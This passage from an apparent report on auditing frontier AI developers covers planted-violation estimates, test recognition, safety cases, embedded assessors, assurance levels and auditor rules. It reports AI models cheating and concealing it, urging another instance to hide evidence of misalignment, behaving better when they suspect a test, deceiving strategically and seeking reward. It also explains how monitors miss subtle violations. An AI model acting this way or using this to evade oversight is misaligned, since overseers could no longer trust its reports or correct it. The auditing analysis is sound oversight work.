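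An auditor can estimate the rate of violations by planting fake ones and counting how many the monitors catch. Suppose monitors covered 2 million runs and staff confirmed 40 violations. The auditor then plants 50 fake violations, and the monitors catch 40 of them, or 80%. The true number is therefore probably closer to 50, or one in 40,000 runs. This assumes that real violations are as easy to catch as fake ones. A capable model might hide its actions better than the auditor did, so the true rate could be higher.

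GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed some of what it had done. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared the incidents, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

The argument is reasonable, but it means that neither a high nor a low number of incidents is clearly a good sign. The auditor needs other evidence, such as the results of planted violations and records of what the developer rewarded during training, to tell a better-behaved model from one that is better at hiding misbehaviour. Apollo Research studied the same question in July 2026, when visible misbehaviour was already falling, and found that reinforcement learning, as developers use it in production, makes models more likely to do whatever they believe will earn a reward.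 Such a model could behave well when it expected someone to grade its work and less well otherwise.

### Models that recognise tests

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of whether training could make models more honest. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. They used these as a stand-in for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others.

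*Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, an article in The Decoder, describes an experiment in which researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. The researchers then evaluated the models with 26 test setups covering more than 180 environments, well beyond the situations in the training. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

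However, the models often speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test, and the training made such remarks more explicit. The researchers edited the reasoning to see whether this affected behaviour. Covert actions increased when they removed the idea of being in a test and decreased when they added it, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

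The study is good evidence that awareness of a test can change what a model does, because the researchers changed that awareness directly. It is much weaker evidence about how often models deceive people in ordinary work, because the researchers designed artificial situations to provoke scheming. The two models also predate GPT-5, and the study couldn't establish how they would behave when they had no reason to suspect a test.

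Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but breaks the rules in 5% of the rest. Its measured failure rate will be 1%, but if it never suspects a test in ordinary use, its real failure rate will be 5%.

Models have continued to recognise tests. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of evaluations, and in May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Auditors should be willing to do the same when test results don't support a conclusion.

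Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on real internal tasks, with the same tools and untidy instructions that staff use. They can also report results separately for runs in which the model appeared to recognise the test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low number of mentions doesn't prove that the test was convincing.

Reasoning traces, the notes that many models write while working on a problem, may also become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI says models become harder to monitor as their capabilities grow. Auditors should check even clean traces against logs of what the model did.

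### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Outside testers often receive a model before its developer has finished it. Apollo Research tested a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the Opus 4 snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic kept working on the model afterward, so the result is a useful warning but doesn't establish how the released model behaved.

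Later training can also make a model worse. The Decoder reports that in the 2025 study, researchers gave a model safety training and then trained it further on performance alone, and its deceptive actions increased again. An auditor who tested the model between those two steps would have underestimated how deceptive the final version was.

To check that the tested and deployed weights are the same, the developer can calculate a hash for each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor records the hash of the tested weights and compares it with the hash of the deployed weights. If the two differ, the auditor should repeat at least the most important tests on the deployed model. The hashes don't cover filters, tools or instructions, so the auditor has to compare those separately.

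### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures are serious enough that even one in a million would be too many. The formula for sampling approvals also works for model tests. Rearranged, it gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a failure rate *p*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
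|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 10 |

Testers could practically run about 3 million trials if each were a short question. If each were a ten-minute agent task, the trials would take 57 years one after another, or three weeks with 1,000 running at once. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from one in a million to about 1.6 in a million. To bring it back to one in a million, the testers would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures.

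All these trials also have to be scored. An automated scorer that wrongly flags one clean trial in 10,000 would produce about 300 false alarms for people to read. A scorer that misses real failures is more dangerous, because it makes a bad model look good.

The formula also requires independent trials, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. Testers can't get 3 million independent trials by running 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each, because a model that passes a scenario once will probably pass it again. Statisticians have a standard correction for this, where *N* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of repeats per scenario, and *r* is the correlation between repeats:

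effective number of trials = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3 million trials provide about as much evidence as 6,000 independent ones. They would rule out a failure rate of roughly one in 2,000, but not one in a million.

Agents that can communicate make this worse. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had been sharing information, so their behavior didn't amount to 700 independent observations, and it wouldn't have even if they had all behaved well.

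A failure rate measured on random requests doesn't measure resistance to deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose requests at random. Suppose one request in a million gets past a filter. An attacker can use software to try variations until one works, then send that one every time. The filter's failure rate is then close to 100% for that attacker and anyone the attacker tells. Random testing can describe accidents in ordinary use, but the hours of expert effort needed to get past the filter are a more informative measure of resistance to attack.

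Developers can reduce the need for huge tests by using several protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection in which, if one fails, others can prevent harm or alert staff. If a model breaks its rules once in 10,000 runs and a monitor misses one violation in 100, a violation would go unnoticed once in a million runs. Testing the model and the monitor separately would take about 30,000 trials, while testing them together would take 3 million.

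But the developer can multiply the two rates only if the monitor is equally good at catching every kind of violation. If the model's rare violations are mostly subtle, the monitor may miss half of them, and the combined rate would be one in 20,000. The auditor therefore also needs to test the layers together, especially on the violations hardest for the monitor to catch.

### Safety cases

No single test can establish that a model is safe, so the developer has to explain how its evidence fits together. It can do this in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found little clarity about what they would look like for frontier models.

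A safety case begins with a main claim, such as "employees can safely use this model to write code". This depends on smaller claims, such as "the model can't reach the internet" and "monitors will catch it if it tries". Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a penetration test. The document should also state its assumptions, including which version of the model it covers and what tools the model has.

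The main advantage for an auditor is that the developer has to state which evidence supports which claim. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviewers tracing those connections to find weak inferences and unstated assumptions. This can reveal that the developer has impressive results about biology but no evidence about the monitors its main claim depends on.

The main danger is that the developer writes the case to support a conclusion it already wants. A long, well-organised document can make thin evidence look convincing. The auditor should ask the developer to include its strongest evidence against the main claim, and search the incident records for more.

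### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, so evidence about an old model may not apply to a new one.

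The proposal covers technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the safeguards include:

- cleaning training data and not rewarding models that cheat
- tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress
- attacking sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier training runs to find gaps
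- storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them
- monitoring live with "high recall", meaning that the monitors catch most violations

Under OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review the documentation for a training run, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

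An auditor could already check some of this, such as whether anyone can alter a stored transcript. Other parts need numbers, since "high recall" could mean catching 80% of violations or 99.9%. A threshold for test recognition is useful only if the company sets it before seeing the results. The automatic pause would help when staff miss an alert, but not when they respond and let the work continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026. A stronger rule would keep the run paused until someone with authority had written down why it was safe to resume.

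The guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not the use of a model by employees or customers. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release to outside users. That sequence is sensible, but the safety case has to change at each stage. For example, a case that relies on cutting a model off from the internet no longer holds once an employee gives it a web browser.

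### Testing one argument premise by premise

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo Research will assess inside OpenAI. They can serve as the premises of a sample safety case, with an invented conclusion:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
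3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Conclusion: the model is unlikely to subvert the controls without anyone noticing.

To check the first premise, an auditor would search the training records for cases in which the model earned a reward by breaking rules. Finding such cases would be enough to reject the premise as written, but failing to find any would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a training run produces far more material than anyone can read closely. Apollo Research's finding that production training increases reward-seeking is also a reason to doubt the premise. Reward-seeking may give a model a reason to deceive a weak grader, though it isn't the same as subversion.

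The second premise depends on the word "strong". If the model recognised most of the tests, good results would mean little. The auditor would want the results for the most realistic tests, an outside team's attempt to do better, and a list of situations nobody tested.

One counterexample would disprove the third premise, and there may already be one for some models. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. Whether these attempts disprove the premise depends on where they happened and what "subversion" means, so the developer needs to define the word before the auditor starts counting incidents. The premise also covers only past behavior, and a model that behaved well without internet access might not behave well with it.

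The second and third premises depend on the fourth. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, clean tests and records may only mean that subversion went unnoticed. The auditor should therefore test the fourth premise first, using planted examples, and test it again for every new model.

A conclusion can be weakly supported even when each premise is fairly strong. If the four premises were independent and an auditor were 90% confident in each, the auditor could be only about 66% confident that all four were true (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). The auditor can't simply multiply the numbers here, because the second and third premises both rely on the fourth. The argument also lacks a premise that future use will resemble the conditions of the assessment.

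The auditor could reject the conclusion as too broad and support a narrower one:

> "From January to June, the company monitored 98% of internal runs of this checkpoint. The monitors caught 45 of the 50 violations we planted. Staff investigated every alert and confirmed no attempt at subversion. The model had no internet access during this period, and our conclusion does not apply if the company grants it."

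## Setting the auditor's access and the level of assurance

To report that a developer monitored 98% of a model's internal runs, an auditor needs a full list of those runs and the monitoring records to compare it with. Testing the public version, for however long, wouldn't provide either. Before starting work, the auditor should write down each conclusion the report might contain, decide what evidence would support it, and ask the developer for access to that evidence. If the developer refuses, the auditor has to narrow the conclusion or drop it.

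### What each kind of access can support

| Access | A conclusion it can support | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product refused 497 of 500 listed requests | What the model could do without its filters |
| Versions with safeguards removed | Skilled testers could not get a working cyberattack out of the model | Whether the public product's safeguards work |
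| Model internals | A little retraining did not bring out a hidden ability | Whether a different kind of retraining would |
| Training records | The test questions were not in the training data | How the finished model behaves |
| Monitoring logs | Monitors covered 98% of the logged runs | What happened in runs that left no log |
| Governance papers | The safety committee approved each release before launch | Whether its members felt free to refuse |
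| Staff interviews | Engineers on call knew how to stop a run | Whether they would do it the night before a launch |

An auditor who uses the public interface can pose as an ordinary customer, which makes the model less likely to detect that it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues want developers to set generous limits on how many requests an auditor can send. At 100 requests a day, a test that needs 3 million requests would take about 82 years.

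A developer can also let the auditor see logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, but its logits show a 45% chance of starting the answer with "Sure". The auditor learns from one request that the model could easily have started to comply. With access only to the answers, the auditor would have to repeat the request many times to learn this.

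Testing a model without safeguards shows what someone could get from it after stealing it or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says that some outside cybersecurity tests use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability, and that these tests don't show how its public products normally behave. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

Access to a model's internals means access to its weights and to its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a request). An auditor who has the weights can retrain a copy of the model. If a few hours of training turn a model that failed every hacking task into one that passes most of them, the original test probably missed an ability the model already had.

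Auditors can use training records to explain a suspiciously good test result. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that John Steidley, of the research group Palisade Research, thinks outsiders need these records to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a shutdown-resistance test. Such a model might accept shutdown in every test but resist it in an unfamiliar situation.

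Some claims are more about the company than the model. METR notes that the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring, and on a survey of how staff used models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but nobody could have checked it by using the public product.

To review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. These sources are more useful together. For example, an engineer can explain why a log has a gap, and an auditor can use the log to correct the engineer's dates.

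### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor spends longer on the audit, has more access to the company and relies less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Scope and duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system and the decisions about it, for a few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal papers; key staff | Most of the company's statements, and that practice matches the documents |
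| AAL-2 | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs and computing records; decision records; staff from several departments | That the unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3 | All the company's activities, for several years | Full model internals and training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
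| AAL-4 | All activities and the hardware behind them, continuously | Tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

Suppose a developer says that it has trained no models except the 12 on its list. An AAL-1 auditor accepts a written statement to that effect. An AAL-2 auditor compares the list with samples of computing records, which might expose a careless omission but probably not a run that someone deliberately hid. An AAL-3 auditor tracks the company's computing all year, so a large run would be hard to hide. An AAL-4 auditor also inspects chips and data centres to check whether the company has falsified the records.

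Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1, the level they recommend as a minimum for frontier AI in general. They concede that some other industries wouldn't call such work an audit.

AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might include any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best available at the time. The extra work at AAL-2 includes reproducing some of the company's own evaluations and checking that the tested models are the ones in use. An auditor can therefore catch a company that follows its policies sloppily or reports only its favourable results.

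They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer in Illinois, would spend about 0.2% of that revenue on a $1 million audit. If these estimates are about right, cost is a poor reason for the largest developers to stop at AAL-1.

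Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. AAL-3 depends on reliable accounting for a company's computing, and AAL-4 depends on ways to detect tampering with the hardware. They think AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China, because each side would expect the other to cheat.

According to a January 2026 estimate, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment started soon. Those dates look optimistic, because in November 2026 OpenAI was still restricting which of its employees an evaluator could talk to.

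### How levels differ from modules and from accountants' terms

Each module adds a subject to an audit, and the level describes how thoroughly the auditor examines that subject. A developer could undergo all six modules at AAL-1, with a few weeks of tests and interviews on each, or a year-long audit of cyber capability alone. The first audit would cover more subjects but examine them less thoroughly, so neither could replace the other.

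The AALs reflect an audit's breadth as well as its depth, because AAL-1 covers one system and AAL-3 covers the whole company. A project that examines one training run in great detail therefore doesn't fit any level well. Auditors could state a separate level for each part of an audit, such as AAL-2 for biological safeguards and AAL-1 for governance. Any overall level should be the lowest of these, or a company could advertise AAL-2 based only on its biology results.

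The names are also confusing, because Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", a term that accountants already use differently. An accountant's limited or reasonable assurance applies only to the claim in the report, and that claim can be very narrow. METR's own SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance about the design of one platform's controls on one day. An accountant could also give reasonable assurance that a safety committee met before each of nine releases, after seeing almost nothing else of the company. An audit report should therefore state both the accountant's level and the AAL, and nobody should convert one into the other.

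### OpenAI's four agreements

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who has access to a developer's internal systems for an extended period. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing such evaluators into AI laboratories. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised them "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

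Apollo has the longest stated engagement. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months on the four claims about subversion, including any attempts by models to weaken the controls on their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the staff will get relevant code and datasets, records of training runs that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

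OpenAI says, in text quoted by thezvi, that it lets METR set its own priorities within the company's largest reinforcement learning run and gives it checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour that METR proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but haven't settled its scope.

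Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to selected models, test results and safety case documents. A second engagement of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also give it information on how test results affect release decisions. That would bring its work closer to an audit, because even good tests do little for safety if managers ignore the results.

thezvi compares Goodfire's project to contract work, which seems fair, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't designed to give outsiders a conclusion about the company.

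### The dispute over staff and internal messages

Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in the same report that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and says none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

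The rule about unapproved employees could do more damage than the approved list. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 20 employees at random has about an 18% chance of reaching at least one of the 10. If each of the 10 independently has a 10% chance of approaching the assessor privately, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Employees are less likely to approach the assessor if they know the company will hear about the conversation first.

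Internal messages matter because staff write them without an auditor in mind. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders investigated an alert and let the test continue. A formal summary might have recorded only that they had resolved the alert, but their messages could show whether anybody disagreed.

Other critics compare the terms with Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, and Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued it, but the published terms support their main point. Assessors can talk only to approved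 employees and cannot read internal messages, which is less access than an employee would normally have.

thezvi makes a more serious criticism, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Better access to Slack wouldn't fix that. The assessors would need a different assignment.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and request official statements about things they learn informally. These are real concessions, although an employee with a complaint about management may not want management to arrange the meeting. The lack of standards is a reasonable excuse for starting small, but it doesn't explain why the access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive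 promised.

The limits may also affect what Apollo can conclude. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in December that Nightingale researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic had announced a broader arrangement a month earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

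Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. UA.News instead describes these as categories that Anthropic can have removed from METR's published reports. If METR can study the architecture but not publish it, METR can still use it to reach a conclusion.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information, and METR is in the highest tier. The tiers also differ in how much control Anthropic keeps over publication. A company that says it has "outside evaluators" could mean any of these tiers, so readers should ask which one.

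Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get much larger teams and that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Krell's firm sells security services, but he is right about the volume of material. Six people working eight hours a day, at ten minutes a run, would need about 490 working days to read the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched after the Hugging Face attack. They will have to take samples, search with AI tools, and leave some subjects unexamined.

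### The level each arrangement reaches

These placements are judgements based on the announced terms. An assessor could do less work than the access allows.

| Arrangement | Subject | Main gap | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Possibly model architecture; a small team for the whole company | AAL-2, if the work lasts for months |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Governance, internal messages and free contact with staff | AAL-1, with some evidence at AAL-2 |
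| METR at OpenAI | One training run | Everything outside that run | AAL-1, with some evidence at AAL-2 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests | Wider company practices, and how managers use the results | AAL-1 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | A conclusion for outsiders | None |

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. To reach AAL-3, METR would need authority to examine anything it chose and a way to account for all of Anthropic's major training runs. Brundage and colleagues would also require several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than Anthropic.

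Apollo's four months and access to training records would suit an AAL-2 audit, but its agreed claims are almost entirely about models. AAL-2 also requires evidence about how the company makes decisions, including records of past incidents and interviews with security, policy and product staff.

OpenAI's four projects together don't provide a higher level of assurance either. Transluce might find that the alignment tests miss some kind of deception, while METR finds odd behaviour of that kind in the training run. Someone would have to connect the two findings, but the agreements don't appear to appoint a lead auditor. Appointing one and adding a check of OpenAI's safety commitments would probably raise the level of assurance more than lengthening any single project.

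### Legitimate reasons to limit access

Developers have some good reasons for restricting what auditors see. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an indiscreet researcher could carry a training method from one to the other without copying a file. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry about this kind of leak. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law can restrict access to some datasets, and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

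A model without safeguards can also be dangerous when an auditor runs it. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of a test. A developer can reasonably insist that an auditor run such a model only in an environment that both sides have checked.

Tight physical security doesn't have to prevent detailed work. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. They could still see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, and OpenAI received a 61-page report at the end.

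Company devices and escorts may let the developer watch what the auditor tests. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent this, because a company that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them. A developer could, for example, let its security staff record who opened which files but keep the test questions and results from the people who train its models.

Other safeguards come from company takeovers, in which buyers have to examine a competitor's secrets before the deal closes. They use a "clean room", where people can study sensitive material but can't take it away. Only a small "clean team" may enter, and its members stay out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. An auditor could divide its work similarly, so that whoever examines the weights' security never sees the research plans. Nondisclosure agreements and penalties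 for leaks support these arrangements. METR published its own approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a computer chip, may eventually let an auditor test a model without the developer seeing the tests or the auditor seeing the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, according to Brundage and colleagues, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

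These methods weaken the case for completely denying auditors access to sensitive information. Model architecture, for example, is valuable to competitors. But if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read its written reasoning would catch less, and an auditor assessing those monitors would need to know. The developer could show the design to one member of the audit team in a locked room, and that person could tell the others only whether it changes their conclusion.

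Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw a negative inference, as financial auditors can. For instance, the auditor would treat missing monitoring logs as a sign that the monitoring may have failed. But a company may be unable to explain a genuine security reason without revealing the secret it is protecting, so Brundage and colleagues also want an independent mediator to settle such disputes quickly. Otherwise, an argument over one set of logs could outlast a six-week audit.

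## Who may sign the report and what it must say

Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature on every audit report, but no exam or licence qualifies a person to audit a frontier developer. The likely candidates for lead auditor are accountants, who know how to audit a company, and AI evaluators, who know how to test a model.

### Accountants and AI evaluators

James and Chase Malackowski compare the two groups in The Korea Times. Large accounting firms can already audit an organisation against written controls, which is the kind of audit Illinois requires. The Malackowskis expect these firms to hire technical staff easily enough, but to have more trouble fitting their expertise into an audit method. Evaluators have the expertise, but they test models and don't normally report on a company's compliance. (The Malackowskis founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they could gain from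 the new profession they call for.)

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused all 500 requests in a biological weapons test. An accountant would probably ask who chose the requests and whether any other model was released untested, but might not realise that the requests were too easy to refuse. An evaluator would be more likely to notice that, but might never ask for a full list of models.

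An accounting firm and a technical evaluator could do the audit together. Illinois accepts an auditor with experience "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm can hire an evaluator for the technical work. An evaluator could also lead the audit and hire accountants, provided the team follows generally accepted auditing standards.

An accountant who leads the team but can't judge a biology test could ask a second evaluator to review the first evaluator's methods. That would cost more, but it's better than signing a result that nobody on the team has challenged.

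Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, but she says that neither an accounting background nor a technical one automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

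### What the laws require of auditors

The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 with two California laws, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 covers anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law. SB 813 covers only auditors who want the voluntary state credential, and its entries in the table are factors that the state must consider.

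| Subject | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring frontier safety experts | A team that collectively has the necessary skills | Enough technical experts, and the ability to choose sound tests |
| Conflicts | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No relationship likely to impair independence, and no auditing of one's own work | No operational or management dependence on the developer |
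| Staff who change sides | No specific rule | A 12-month wait before auditing work they were responsible for at the developer; no job talks during the audit | No specific rule |
| Payment | Can't depend on the result | Reasonable payment allowed | Market rates that don't depend on the result |
| Records | The developer keeps the full report while a model is in use, plus five years | The auditor keeps the report and supporting evidence for at least ten years | Poor records can count against the auditor |
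| Penalty for the auditor | None in the act | Removal from the state registry and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of the credential |

The Illinois act bars evaluators from having a financial interest, which would cover shares in the developer but perhaps not a joint research paper. Free computing credits are harder to classify, and a court may eventually have to decide whether they count. The Malackowskis write that many evaluators have research relationships with developers and that Illinois forbids this, but the act is narrower than that.

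AB 1405 is much stricter about auditors who have previously helped a company. An auditor that designed a developer's monitoring system couldn't later audit that system. But the legislature weakened the limits on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job at the developer within days of signing a clean report.

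Under California's AB 1405, licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on independence and report contents if they follow the AICPA's code and attestation standards and their report covers the subjects the law requires. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Accountants therefore don't have to follow two sets of similar rules, but accountants and evaluators doing the same audit could answer to different bodies.

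Illinois's rule on records covers the developer's copy of the report but not the auditor's evidence. If a model caused serious harm two years after a clean audit, investigators would want to know which logs the auditor had read. Auditing standards normally require an auditor to document its work, but California's ten-year rule is clearer.

### What happened to SOC 2

A ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean opinion, but not from replacing a strict auditor the following year. An auditor with four frontier clients that each pay $1 million would risk a quarter of that income by offending one of them.

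SOC 2 auditors already face this kind of pressure. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, describes dozens of software vendors that promise companies SOC 2 "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Most of the vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so some refer customers to firms that can. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, says there are signs that speed may be reducing quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo.

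The tools can collect evidence directly from a company's systems, which is less work than gathering dozens of screenshots. The conflict of interest arises when a vendor promises a good result or an unrealistic deadline and the auditor depends on that vendor for more customers.

The best-known accusation of templated reports concerns Delve, a startup that sells compliance software. In March 2026, an anonymous group of its customers, writing as DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review. One customer says Delve cut its price for a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group claims that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were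 nearly identical.

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that it provided standard templates, not false evidence. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* also describes the dispute as unresolved and says such practices are probably not the norm.

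Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud on its own. METR's SOC 2 report contains some standard text that doesn't quite fit METR, and nobody has accused its auditor of inventing anything. Identical risk assessments and test results would be much stronger evidence, because 494 companies are very unlikely to have the same risks.

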